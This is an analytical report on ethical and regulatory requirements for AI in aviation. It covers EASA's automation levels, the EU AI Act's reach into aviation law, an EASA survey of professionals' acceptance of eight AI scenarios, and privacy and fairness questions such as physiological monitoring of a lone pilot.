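# Ethical requirements for accepting AI in aviation, and the balance between complexity and human oversight

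## AI functions in aviation and who must approve them

Aviation has relied on automation for decades, and almost all of it runs on software that engineers wrote rule by rule. Manufacturers, air navigation service providers and airlines now want to add software whose behaviour comes from data or from inferences over a stored body of knowledge. An *AI function* is a task that such software performs in an aviation system, for example spotting a runway in a camera image or predicting how fast an aircraft will climb.

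An aviation authority has to approve most AI functions that affect safety, and pilots, controllers and engineers then have to work with them. Both the authorities and these professionals set ethical conditions as well as technical ones. They ask about privacy, fairness, responsibility and whether professionals will keep their skills. They also ask whether the person supervising the function can do so effectively, which gets harder as the software gets more complex. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs for the European Union and drafts its aviation safety rules, has published the most detailed treatment of these questions.

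### How learned software differs from an autopilot

To hold an altitude, a conventional autopilot compares the altitude the pilot selected with the one the instruments measure, then moves the controls by an amount calculated with a formula that an engineer wrote. A reviewer can trace each line of the code to a requirement, and a tester can check that the line meets it.

Developers build a learned function differently. In supervised learning, the method that EASA covers most fully in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), they start with a large set of examples and label each with the right answer. A model with adjustable numbers, called parameters, produces an output for each example. A cost function measures how far each output is from the label, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the gap. After many rounds the model gives good answers, but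 nobody has written the rule it uses, so a runway detector trained this way contains no code that describes a runway.

Assurance evidence for a machine-learning model has to come from the quality of its training data and from its performance on data not used in training. EASA acknowledges that existing software assurance methods do not fit learning processes, and it proposes a new discipline for them called "learning assurance".

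Besides supervised learning, AI techniques include unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties for its actions in a training environment. Knowledge-based systems do not learn from data, but they differ from an autopilot because their reasoning engine draws conclusions from stored facts and logic.

EASA first defined AI as "any technology that appears to emulate the performance of a human", which is loose enough to include an old autopilot. The newer definition, which Waller reproduces in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, depends on whether the technology *infers* from its inputs how to generate an output. This excludes an autopilot that only follows a written formula.

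Four examples show what the difference amounts to at work:

- **Cockpit.** On a conventional instrument approach, an autopilot follows a radio beam to the runway. EASA has worked through a visual landing guidance system with the company Daedalean, in which a learned model finds the runway in camera images.
- **Air traffic control.** Controllers' software predicts where each flight will be in the next minutes. A conventional tool calculates the climb from performance tables for the aircraft type, whereas a learned one estimates the rate of climb or descent from the record of past flights.
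- **Maintenance.** A model trained on X-ray, ultrasonic or thermal images marks likely damage for an inspector.
- **Crew planning.** Conventional planning software searches for a cheap roster that satisfies written limits on duty and rest. A learned tool might predict from earlier seasons which duties will fall apart through delay or sickness, and propose where to hold crews on standby. Neither Issue 02 nor Waller's overview of use cases includes crew planning, so this one is an illustration and not a case that EASA has examined.

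The machine-learned component is rarely the whole system. In the landing example, conventional software would still prepare the camera image and send the result to a display, and the existing rules for such software still cover those parts.

### Who has to accept an AI function, and what each can refuse

The manufacturer or service provider applies for approval, and an aviation authority decides. The authority has the most direct power to refuse, because it can withhold the certificate or approval, or grant it for a narrower use than the applicant wanted. EASA has said that it will initially reject machine learning in the most safety-critical items. In Europe, EASA certifies designs, while national authorities license pilots and supervise most airlines.

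The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and supervises airlines in the United States. It also runs the country's air traffic control, so it would both approve and use a machine-learning tool for American controllers. An aircraft design certified in Europe also needs FAA acceptance before an American airline can use it, and American designs likewise need European acceptance for use in Europe. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets international standards that its member states write into national law. ICAO does not certify aircraft and cannot refuse an individual AI function.

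EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, suggested that an AI tool used inside an approved organisation might not need separate qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check in a safety-related activity, the tool needs qualification that matches the risk. A tool that finds damage in images could fall into either category. It supplements the inspection if an inspector examines every image anyway, but the inspector depends on it if it selects which images the inspector sees.

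Approval allows an organisation to use an AI function but does not require it to. The *deployer* (the airline, maintenance company or air navigation service provider that would use the function) can decline to buy it, switch it off, or limit it to certain routes, shifts or tasks.

The *end user* is the pilot, controller or engineer who works with the function. End users have more power to reject a recommendation than to prevent a tool's introduction. A captain has final authority over the aircraft and can disregard a recommendation, but an employer can make an approved tool part of the job, and no licensing rule gives an individual pilot a veto over its introduction. Pilots and controllers therefore do most of their refusing collectively, through associations that negotiate with employers and comment on draft rules. They can also refuse by not using a tool they have been given. EASA warned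 the Asia-Pacific directors that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system's outputs, and a function that its users under-trust can go unused even if it passes every test.

Passengers and people who live under flight paths have no formal opportunity to refuse an AI function. They can respond to public consultations, press their legislators or choose another airline, but passengers can hardly refuse a function they have not been told about. EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0 (May 2023) listed public confidence in AI-enabled aviation products among the issues the agency had yet to address.

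### EASA's levels, and where the human stops deciding

EASA sorts AI functions by how much the human hands over to them. The scale in Issue 02 began at Level 1, and EASA has since added a Level 0 for analysis that runs in the background. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft that would succeed Issue 02, sets out all the levels.

| Level | What the AI function does | Who decides |
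|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with an end user | The human; the output has no link to a decision |
| 1A: human augmentation | Sharpens what the end user perceives | The end user, who also carries out every action |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | Helps the end user choose a decision or action | The end user, who also carries out every action |
| 2A: cooperation | Selects and carries out actions that help the end user reach the end user's own goal | The end user, or the function under the end user's direction |
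| 2B: collaboration | Works with the end user towards a shared goal, from a shared picture of the situation | Either one, with the end user able to override at any time |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Makes decisions and acts on them | The function, while a person monitors from a distance and can step in |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | Makes decisions and acts on them | The function, with no person involved |

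The runway detector could be at almost any of these levels, depending on its use. If it only stored its detections for later analysis, it would be at Level 0. Highlighting the runway on the pilot's display would put it at Level 1A, and recommending that the crew abandon the landing would put it at Level 1B. At Level 2, the system would steer towards the runway while the crew watched and could take over. At Level 3, it would land the aircraft on its own authority. The learned model might be the same in every case, so the level describes how people and the system divide the work, and an assessor can learn little about the software from it.

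*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* calls the step from Level 2 to Level 3 the most important one. This is true of legal authority, because the end user keeps full oversight and remains accountable up to Level 2B, while at Level 3 the system has full authority to decide and act. EASA treats accountability at Levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice and says that it will need to be reconsidered for Level 3.

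For the end user, though, the break comes earlier, between Level 1 and Level 2. At Level 1, nothing happens until the end user has chosen it. At Level 2, the function can select an action and carry it out first, so the end user's job changes from deciding to noticing bad choices in time, even if the override button works perfectly.

AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a report from EASA's September 2026 AI conference in Cologne, describes FOR-DEC AI, a system that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, insists that the pilot remains the decision-maker. On that description, the product belongs at Level 1, provided crews weigh the options and do not simply take the first one on the list.

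### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Manufacturers of most aviation products do not have to satisfy that section directly.

The Act lists product laws in two sections of its Annex I. Products under the laws in Section A are directly subject to the high-risk regime. For high-risk systems in products under the laws in Section B, only a handful of the Act's articles apply. One of these, Article 108, amends the EU's basic civil aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139. It requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. This duty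 falls on the Commission, so applicants will meet the requirements later, in whatever form the Commission and EASA have given them in aviation law, and the aviation authorities will enforce them. Taking the requirements into account is a weaker obligation than applying them, which leaves EASA room to adapt a requirement to the way aviation already works.

The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 kept and widened this route. The European Parliament and Council added the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation law, including those on air operations and aerodromes, in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They called the change a technical correction and said that it should not interfere with the sector's existing governance, conformity assessment and enforcement. The online commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* rightly treats it as a narrower change than the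 one for machinery, which the omnibus moved from Section A to Section B, in effect putting it on the same indirect route as aviation.

The omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028 and redefined "safety component". Software used solely for efficiency, convenience or non-safety aspects of user assistance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Much crew-planning software seems to fall outside this definition, although a tool whose errors left pilots short of rest might still be covered.

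The indirect route covers most aviation uses, but crew planning can be an exception. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses by purpose, whatever the industry, and employment is one of them. An airline tool that allocates work according to individual behaviour or personal traits could therefore come under the Act directly from 2 December 2027.

### What binds anyone today

EASA is turning Article 108 into aviation rules through rulemaking task RMT.0742. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the task, divides the work into four parts: a general framework, accompanying guidance, adaptations for the aviation domains that Article 108 names, and adaptations for other domains such as aerodromes. It lists seventeen regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from aircraft design to ground handling. EASA wrote the terms of reference before the omnibus brought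 aerodromes within the duty, so the line between the last two parts is now less clear.

EASA published the first product of this task, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that responds to the Act's high-risk requirements. It covers Level 1 and 2 systems, which assist people or work cooperatively with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave the consultation period as three months, but comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses, and that a second proposal would adapt the general framework to individual aviation domains. Airlines and manufacturers will not know exactly what rules apply to them until that second proposal is published.

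The concept papers accompany the rulemaking and explore topics that the rules do not yet cover. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and knowledge-based AI to the techniques covered. It also covers Level 3, where the end user may be remote or absent.

None of these EASA texts is binding law. NPA 2025-07 is a proposal and the new Issue 03 is a draft. Issue 02 is finished, but EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance and does not promise approval to applicants who follow it. The law in force consists of the existing aviation regulations, which were not written with machine-learned software in mind, and the Commission's duty under Article 108 and the omnibus.

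Where the ordinary certification requirements do not cover a novel feature, EASA can write a *special condition*, an extra requirement that the applicant must meet to get a certificate for that one product. EASA reported in its Roadmap 2.0 that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way. A manufacturer that asks EASA to certify a learned function now may therefore have to meet parts of a non-binding paper years before any general rule imposes them on its competitors.

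## What acceptance means, and how aviation professionals rated eight cases

EASA surveyed 231 aviation professionals about their attitudes to AI functions. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports that their ratings of eight hypothetical cases were slightly favourable, averaging 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. That average is a poor guide to any particular AI function, because respondents disagreed with one another in most cases and the subject of the questions often changed from one rating to the next. Their reasons for refusing are more informative, and they include a demand for human oversight in all eight cases.

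### Comfort, trust and acceptance

The survey separates three reactions to an AI function. *Comfort* means feeling relaxed and free from tension and negative thoughts. *Trust* means believing that something is safe and reliable, and *acceptance* means being able to agree to it and approve it.

Comfort, trust and acceptance can differ. In one of the eight cases, a pilot flies alone with help from an AI system on the ground. Sensors track the pilot's heart, breathing, brain activity, temperature and eye movements so that the system can judge the pilot's workload and decide when to intervene. Respondents rated their comfort with having an AI system take these measurements at 4.22 on average and their acceptance of it at 4.47, which suggests that some people would agree to monitoring that makes them uneasy. Trust averaged only 3.86, but that question was about whether the data would stay private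 and confidential, so a pilot who believed the sensors worked perfectly could still give a low rating because of doubts about the airline.

The order was reversed for an assistant that can start a *go-around*, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs away. Respondents rated their comfort at 4.63 and their acceptance at 4.27. A pilot may be comfortable with such a system in general but not want it to act first close to the ground. But the wording may explain part of the gap, because only the acceptance question referred to a "challenging situation" in which the system would "take over".

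In four of the cases, the comfort and acceptance questions were clearly about different things. For crew rostering, the comfort question was about a fully automated system drawing up the roster, and answers averaged 4.82. The acceptance question was about the same system using data on the respondent's family, social habits and free time, and answers averaged 4.20. The change of subject probably explains most of the difference. The overall means (4.58 for comfort, 4.34 for acceptance and 4.28 for trust) have the same problem, so they are weak evidence that professionals are more comfortable with AI than trusting of it.

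### How EASA ran the survey

EASA sent the questionnaire to its AI community and shared it more widely through digital channels. Respondents had to be aviation professionals who worked with an AI system or were affected by one. The survey was open for three weeks and closed in January 2024, although the report's title dates it to 2024/2025. EASA (2025) announced the results on 4 September 2025.

Each case put the respondent in a role, such as pilot, controller or maintenance expert, and described a future situation at work. Respondents then gave the three ratings. Anyone who rated acceptance from 1 to 3 also got two open questions, one about what would make the situation acceptable and one about other ethical concerns. Respondents could skip ratings, and between 174 and 208 of the 231 answered each one.

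Berlenga averages the three ratings for each case and calls the result the "ethics-based assessment". EASA uses the same name for part of its approval framework, so *survey score* is a clearer term for the average. In the table, "refused" is the share of acceptance ratings that were from 1 to 3.

| Situation | Comfort | Trust | Acceptance | Survey score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system allocates terminals and gates to airlines, with some risk of favouring a few of them | 5.17 | 4.67 | 4.82 | 4.88 | 24% |
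| A controller shares a sector with an AI controller | 4.78 | 4.59 | 4.78 | 4.71 | 20% |
| An AI tool builds crew rosters from personal data | 4.82 | 4.68 | 4.20 | 4.56 | 38% |
| An AI assistant starts a go-around, which the pilot can override | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4.27 | 4.46 | 34% |
| An AI monitor checks radio calls for misunderstandings, and interrupts some voices more than others | 4.89 | 4.11 | 4.30 | 4.43 | 29% |
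| A drone and an AI system inspect an aircraft's structure, and an engineer signs the aircraft off | 4.63 | 4.19 | 4.28 | 4.36 | 35% |
| An AI system monitors a lone pilot's body for signs of workload | 4.22 | 3.86 | 4.47 | 4.18 | 35% |
| A controller takes over heavy traffic after the AI system that normally handles it fails | 3.52 | 3.69 | 3.65 | 3.62 | 49% |

### Reading the scores

Unlike the other cases, the deskilling case in the last row had three questions about the respondents' own manual skills: how comfortable they were with them, how far they trusted them, and whether they accepted that they were ready to work without the AI system. A low rating therefore reflects respondents' doubts about themselves and may not show whether they would refuse the system. The scenario also steered people towards a low rating. In 2035, the controller has long since stopped handling live traffic,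 intervenes about once a year in minor events and practises in a simulator every three months. Then a cyberattack disables the system on a busy day.

Berlenga's summary gives the comfort rating for this case as 3.62, but that is the average of the three ratings. The detailed results put comfort at 3.52. The summary also describes professionals as certain they would lose their skills and convinced they could not recover the situation by hand, but 37% of those who answered had at least a bit of trust in their skills.

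The AI system in the deskilling case does much the same job as the AI controller in the second row. Both detect when aircraft are on course to come too close, work out a solution and talk to crews in synthetic speech. Respondents ranked this technology near the top when asked about working alongside it and at the bottom when asked about coping without it. A controller could, without contradiction, welcome the system on an ordinary day and still insist on regular manual practice.

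Averaging the three ratings also distorts the order of the other seven cases. Rostering has the third-highest survey score but the lowest acceptance rating of the seven and the most refusals. Physiological monitoring has the lowest survey score of the seven, mainly because of worries about data, but comes third on acceptance. The acceptance column, not the survey score, shows what professionals would agree to.

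Berlenga observes that AI replaces or evaluates human performance in the two lowest-scoring cases, and that the highest-scoring case has no direct link to aviation safety. Safety cannot be the whole explanation, because the AI controller is highly safety-critical and still came second. The degree of automation does not explain the order either. The acceptance question on terminals ruled out any human change to the system's decisions, yet that case scored higher than the go-around assistant, which the pilot can override. Personal data fits the rostering refusals well, but it does not account for the refusals over structural inspection. The cases differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate a cause.

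The midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale is 4, not the 3.5 that Berlenga uses, so the overall average is 0.4 above neutral rather than 0.9, and the deskilling score is below neutral. The published spread of answers also implies that chance alone could move a mean by 0.2 to 0.3 in either direction, even if EASA had chosen its respondents at random, so the four cases scoring between 4.36 and 4.56 are effectively tied.

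In some cases, professionals held opposing opinions that cancelled out in the average, so Berlenga is wrong to read those middling averages as a sign that they have no clear opinion and are not polarised. On comfort with physiological monitoring, each of the seven points on the scale received between 12% and 19% of the answers, and only 12.5% chose the neutral one. Responses to the radio monitor come closer to real uncertainty, since 26% had no opinion on whether to accept it. The difference matters to an airline deciding what to do next, because undecided staff may need more information, whereas staff who object to their employer holding data about their bodies will want a safeguard or a right to refuse.

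### Near-agreement on regulation

Respondents agreed much more on regulation. EASA asked about it in six cases, omitting the go-around assistant and structural inspection, although Berlenga's summary claims support for regulation in all eight. The share in favour ranged from 80.5% for terminal allocation to 98.3% for accountability when working with an AI controller. It was 82.7% for rostering, 87.9% for the radio monitor, 89.2% for deskilling and 93.1% for physiological monitoring.

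Professionals can want AI regulated without wanting to keep it out. The AI controller had the fewest refusals of any case and the most support for regulation. This is probably the survey's most useful result for an authority, because it suggests that many professionals will work with advanced AI functions but expect somebody to set the rules first.

In every case, more than half of the respondents who named an overseer chose EASA, from 51.8% for rostering to 76.5% for deskilling. However, EASA itself conducted the survey, partly among its own AI community. For rostering, nearly a third preferred another body, most often a national one such as a labour ministry. One respondent thought EASA should never regulate ethics on its own initiative, because "in a democracy, this is the business of the elected assemblies".

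### Why people refused

In EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 171 of the 231 respondents (74%) rated acceptance from 1 to 3 in at least one case. The report's summary, press release and web page all understate this share as two thirds.

Even the corrected figure needs careful interpretation, because it includes low acceptance ratings in the deskilling case, where 101 people doubted that they were ready to work without the AI system. Some of the 171 may have refused nothing else. The published tables contain 517 refusals, or about three for each of the 171 people, so on average they refused fewer than half of the eight cases EASA described.

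Berlenga broke the objectors' written answers into 2,395 points and sorted them by subject. Of these points, 30% concern the AI system itself, 28% effects on people, 11% the use of data and 6% threats to aviation safety. The remaining quarter covers subjects such as training, loss of competence, explainability and unfair bias.

These are shares of comments, not people. The 64 respondents who refused physiological monitoring made 580 of the comments, about nine each, while the 101 in the deskilling case made 272, fewer than three each. The totals therefore give extra weight to concerns about monitoring, including privacy.

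Many of the points are also conditions for acceptance, because the first open question was about what would make the situation acceptable. Berlenga classifies demands for human oversight as concerns about the system itself. These demands are among the main reasons in all eight cases and add up to 205 points, more than a quarter of that category. This classification also makes the low figure for aviation safety misleading, since a pilot who wants to be able to override a go-around is presumably thinking about safety. Outright rejection of AI is rare by comparison, accounting for 26 of the 580 points on monitoring, 19 of 330 on the go-around assistant and 7 of 283 on structural inspection.

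The objections to each case are more specific than the categories:

- **Physiological monitoring.** People feared that employers would use the data against them, and many found the measurements invasive. Asked what would change their mind, one wrote: "Nothing. Would quit job."
- **Go-around assistant.** Human oversight was the most common demand, followed by worries about accountability. One respondent argued that a pilot may sensibly continue an approach after exceeding a limit, and that an automatic system would cause more go-arounds.
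- **Structural inspection.** Engineers would have to sign for the result of a check that they had not made. Another objection was that a person reduced to monitoring a machine becomes useless, so an operator should either trust the AI fully or use it only to give warnings.
- **Rostering.** Respondents did not want employers to analyse their private lives, even where staff had volunteered the information.
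- **Radio monitor.** The main demands were for a proper definition of the conditions in which the tool works and for adequate performance. Others feared that constant interruptions would wear down people with unusual voices or accents.
- **Terminal allocation.** Objectors wanted the system to perform well and a person to be able to correct unfair results. Some suspected commercial manipulation.
- **AI controller.** Respondents wanted human oversight, more experience with the system and a clear division of responsibility. When EASA asked who should answer for a failure, they most often named the air navigation service provider and least often the human controller.
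- **Deskilling.** The most frequent demand was for regular manual practice, and several people doubted that occasional training could replace it.

*Ethical Concerns of Aviation Professionals Towards AI-Based Systems* (Berlenga, Chambel and Curral, 2025), a companion book chapter, looks at the same question of motives. Berlenga, Chambel and Curral also use eight scenarios and stress human oversight, transparency, data privacy and the risk of deskilling. They call their study exploratory. Berlenga wrote the EASA report and thanks Chambel and Curral in it for their guidance, so the chapter is not independent confirmation.

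### How much weight the survey can carry

The respondents chose to take part, and EASA recruited many of them through a community that already follows AI. About 81% were men, 77.5% were senior professionals, and 76% said they worked directly with AI systems. People who follow AI closely may be more at ease with it than the average line pilot, or better informed about its failures, and the results don't show which effect is stronger.

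Many of the respondents were also rating jobs they do not do. Berlenga divides them into industry (79.7%) and national aviation authorities (17.3%), without separate figures for pilots, controllers or engineers, so the rostering result can't be taken as the opinion of airline crews. The deskilling result reflects respondents' opinions and does not measure controllers' skills. An association negotiating for crews or controllers would need its own survey.

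None of the scenarios included the system's failure rate, so respondents had to make their own assumptions. They also answered before EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper and before the AI Act entered into force. Professionals have since had more than two and a half years of experience with AI, and their opinions could have moved in either direction.

EASA's own presentations overstate what the average measures. The press release describes 4.4 as the professionals' rating of their acceptance, but it is the mean of all three ratings. Waller, in *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, puts the same number on an "ethical scale". But whether people feel comfortable with a system does not establish whether it is fair. The number describes how respondents felt about the cases, so an applicant could not use it to show that a system is ethically sound.

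There is also disagreement about whether higher ratings are desirable. Berlenga concludes from the middling scores that EASA and the industry need more promotion and information-sharing, and that people need time to gain experience. In its position paper on AI, IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, objects to fostering trust as a "branding exercise". It wants trust to result from transparency, certification, understanding and training, and to go no further than a system's known limits justify. IFALPA has the better argument, because a trust rating of 4.28 might be too low for a well-tested system and far too high for a poor one. An authority should therefore not try to raise the rating for its own sake.

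### Other surveys, and the one still to come

Independent surveys address different questions, so they cannot confirm or contradict EASA's scores. *Fostering trust in artificial intelligence in commercial aviation* (Halawi, Miller and Holley, 2024) surveyed 310 professionals across the US commercial sector. Its sample is larger than EASA's, but it measured trust, and a person can trust a system's output while refusing to provide the data it needs.

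Passengers have a different stake because they depend on AI functions that they don't operate or supervise. *Passenger perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in airline operations* reports a survey of 320 airline passengers in Spain on their attitudes to AI in areas including air traffic management and predictive maintenance. The survey cannot represent European passengers as a whole because it covers only one country, and it leaves out people who live under flight paths.

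EASA has surveyed the public on a larger scale before, though not about AI. AIN's *EASA Surveys Europeans To Assess Public Acceptance of Urban Air Mobility* (2021) reports that more than four-fifths of the 4,000 people surveyed in six metropolitan areas had a positive initial attitude to urban air mobility, which includes air taxis and delivery drones. These first impressions of a new industry are not comparable with ratings of specific situations at work.

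Berlenga's report promised a second AI survey, for the general public, "in the coming months", but no results seem to have been published by early October 2026. According to Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*, an undated Romanian news report, EASA was preparing the survey for 2026 with five scenarios: automatic drone landing, air traffic planning before flights, predictive maintenance, autonomous taxiing and airport planning. It would also cover how far people think human operators must be able to intervene.

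Money.ro reports that EASA wants to compare the public's answers with the professionals'. On the published list of scenarios, only airport planning, which includes gate allocation, closely matches a case that the professionals rated. Predictive maintenance partly overlaps with structural inspection, but the list has no counterpart to physiological monitoring or rostering, where the professionals objected most strongly to the use of personal data.

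## The ethical requirements, with privacy and fairness as test cases

A safety requirement limits how often and how badly an AI function may cause accidents or injuries, while an ethical requirement limits how the function, and the organisation that uses it, may treat people even if nobody gets hurt. A system that monitors a pilot's heart and eyes could detect overload perfectly and still wrong the pilot if the airline used the recordings to decide promotions. A rostering tool could meet every limit on duty time and rest and still give the same people the worst duties every month.

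Some faults are both unsafe and unfair. If a speech recogniser often mishears pilots with a particular accent, it can fail to notice when one of them repeats an altitude wrongly, and it also serves those pilots worse than their colleagues. EASA's ethical objectives have the most force in such cases, and much less where a system wrongs somebody without endangering a flight.

### From seven requirements to eight objectives

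EASA took its ethical framework from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. In 2019 the group named four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability) and drew up seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
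6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

A year later the group added the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a set of questions developers can use to check their own systems. Neither document is binding.

EASA reworded the questions for aviation in Issue 02 and built its ethics-based assessment on them, but it treated the seven requirements very unequally. Applicants answer the questions on robustness and transparency, and most of those on human oversight, by meeting technical objectives elsewhere in the concept paper. They answer the privacy questions by complying with data protection law. EASA covers the auditability and risk management parts of accountability and regards the rest as outside its remit. It also wrote eight objectives specifically for the assessment.

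| Objective | What the applicant must do | Conditions in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| ET-01 | Carry out an ethics-based assessment | Any system that uses machine learning |
| ET-02 | Ensure that the system carries no risk of over-reliance, attachment, addictive behaviour or manipulation | None |
| ET-03 | Comply with EU and national data protection law, and confirm it | Systems that use personal data |
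| ET-04 | Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias in data sets and models | Only as far as the bias could harm performance and safety |
| ET-05 | Tell end users that they are dealing with an AI system, and whether it records personal data | The notice about data applies only if the system records any |
| ET-06 | Analyse and reduce harm to the environment and human health over the system's life | None |
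| ET-07 | Identify the new skills that people will need, and fill gaps in training | None |
| ET-08 | Assess the risk of deskilling and counter it with training | Stricter at Level 2B than at Level 2A |

EASA also scales its objectives to the application, so even an objective worded without conditions may not apply to every AI function. In Waller's roadmap presentation, some ethical objectives start at Level 1 and others only at Level 2.

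EASA lets applicants offset gaps in explainability or learning assurance with extra safeguards, but they cannot use safeguards or other evidence to make up for gaps in the ethics-based assessment. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft Issue 03 still requires the full assessment for every application.

The objectives differ a good deal in strictness. ET-02 is absolute as written, and no manufacturer could prove that a system carries "no risk" of over-reliance. EASA makes it workable by treating reliance as over-reliance only when the end user can no longer oversee the system, so the applicant has to test whether end users still can. The test wouldn't reveal an emotional attachment, because a person can be attached to a system and still supervise it well.

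ET-04 is much looser. EASA expects the applicant to make everyone involved in development aware of unfair bias, for example through a policy, procedures or controls. An applicant could do this and still deliver a model that works badly for one group of people, because this method does not require it to compare results between groups.

Under ET-06, EASA asks whether the system could directly affect human health, "including the right to physical, mental and moral integrity". This question is oddly placed among others about fuel burn and aircraft noise. An applicant that hands ET-06 to its environmental department may never consult anyone who knows about body sensors or stress at work.

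EASA also encourages applicants to consider effects on jobs and society, but it leaves judging their answers to the competent European or national authority.

### What changed in the 2025 proposal

The AI Act seems to have changed how EASA treats fairness in NPA 2025-07, its proposed rules on AI trustworthiness. Article 10 of the Act requires data to be examined for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. Issue 02 dealt with bias only where it could harm performance and safety. The slides that Waller presented in November 2025 omit that condition and require applicants to avoid unfair bias in data sets and trained models during operations. Applicants would then have to address bias that harms people even if it does not affect flight safety. However, the slides are a summary, and the full provision may still contain the condition.

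Two other duties on Waller's list apply only at Level 2. The applicant must ensure that the system carries no risk of attachment, addictive behaviour or manipulation. It must also ensure that the system and its concept of operations (the description of how people will use it) have no "socially unacceptable characteristics". That phrase gives an applicant little to test. Pilots might find constant physiological monitoring of a lone pilot socially unacceptable while passengers accept it, so somebody has to decide whose opinion counts.

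Limiting the manipulation requirement to Level 2 is also questionable. A Level 1B assistant only makes recommendations, but the order in which it lists the options can steer a tired crew. Article 14 of the AI Act warns about over-reliance, particularly on systems that provide information or recommendations.

EASA has moved some objectives rather than dropping them. Waller shows that it moved over-reliance to the human-factors provisions, and the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI to explainability. The skills objectives also appear to have moved to human factors. This is probably an improvement, since human-factors specialists can measure over-reliance in a simulator, whereas an ethics questionnaire mostly collects assurances.

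The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, made its objections to the proposal public in Halldale's training trade article *Navigating the Runway*. ECA warned against rules that could be read as giving AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical work, which is an objection to Level 2 itself. It also objected to commercial or punitive use of the data pilots generate.

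EASA told Halldale that its proposal sets clear expectations on data governance, but EASA and ECA seem to mean different things by that term. EASA's expectations are mostly about quality: data should represent the operating conditions, its origin should be traceable, and test data should be independent of training data. ECA is asking who may use the data, for what, and who profits. A manufacturer could meet all of EASA's quality expectations with data that the pilots never agreed to share.

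### Monitoring a pilot's body

The lone pilot in EASA's survey, whose body an AI system on the ground monitors for signs of workload, is a hard case for privacy. A workload reading is useful for perhaps a minute, after which the system could delete it. But an airline might want to keep the readings to improve training, compare pilots, or sell to a manufacturer. In their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA accept that such monitoring may offer valuable data for safety. They want it to be voluntary and used only for supportive and safety-related purposes, not for surveillance, punishment or commercial exploitation.

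Deleting all the data immediately would conflict with EASA's safety objectives. Under Issue 02, EASA expects applicants to identify the data they need to record to detect declining performance in service and check that their design assumptions still hold. For a workload monitor, that data would have to include body measurements. The manufacturer could keep a limited sample without names for a fixed period, but on a single-pilot flight the date and flight number are enough to identify the pilot. Removing those as well would protect the pilot but make the record less useful to an accident investigator.

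Data protection law favours keeping a smaller record. The National Law Review reports that in November 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor advised against indiscriminate collection and storage of personal data by AI systems. That guidance is for EU institutions and agencies, including EASA, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) holds airlines to the same principle.

Consent is a weak basis for this kind of monitoring. Under the GDPR, it has to be freely given, and an employee who fears losing a job or a promotion can hardly give it freely. If an airline may fly with one pilot only while the monitor is running, a pilot who refuses the sensors cannot fly that operation. Consent would then be a formality, so the airline would need a different legal basis and the pilot would need enforceable limits on what happens to the data. Voluntary participation makes more sense in simulator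 training, provided that declining does not affect a pilot's session or grade.

EASA's objectives do not settle any of this. Under ET-05, the pilot is told that the system records personal data but gets no right to object. ET-03 refers the applicant to its data protection officer and the national authority, and EASA accepts a record or an impact assessment as confirmation. EASA therefore checks that someone has considered privacy, but not whether the monitoring is justified.

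Pilots may care more about who sees their data than about how much is collected. A pilot's licence depends on a medical certificate, and a heart trace recorded to measure workload could reveal an irregular rhythm. If the trace stays in the cockpit and the system sends the ground only a message that workload is high, few people can misuse it. If the raw signal goes to the airline, a manager or company doctor could use it to end the pilot's career. But withholding it is also risky, because the irregular rhythm may be a real danger to the pilot and everyone on board. A reasonable arrangement would be to tell the pilot and a doctor bound by confidentiality, but not the airline's managers.

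The best argument for monitoring pilots is that it could detect incapacitation. With two pilots, a colleague can see that something is wrong and take over. When a pilot collapses alone, nobody is there to take over, but a monitoring system could alert the ground or start an automatic landing. Most people would probably accept some loss of privacy for that.

The strength of this argument depends on how accurate the detector is. Suppose a pilot became incapacitated on one flight in 100,000, and the detector never missed a case but raised a false alarm on one flight in 1,000. Over 100,000 flights it would raise one true alarm and about 100 false ones, and in each false alarm the ground would intervene against a fit pilot. These figures are illustrative, but the problem arises with any rare event, and an applicant would need to provide real figures.

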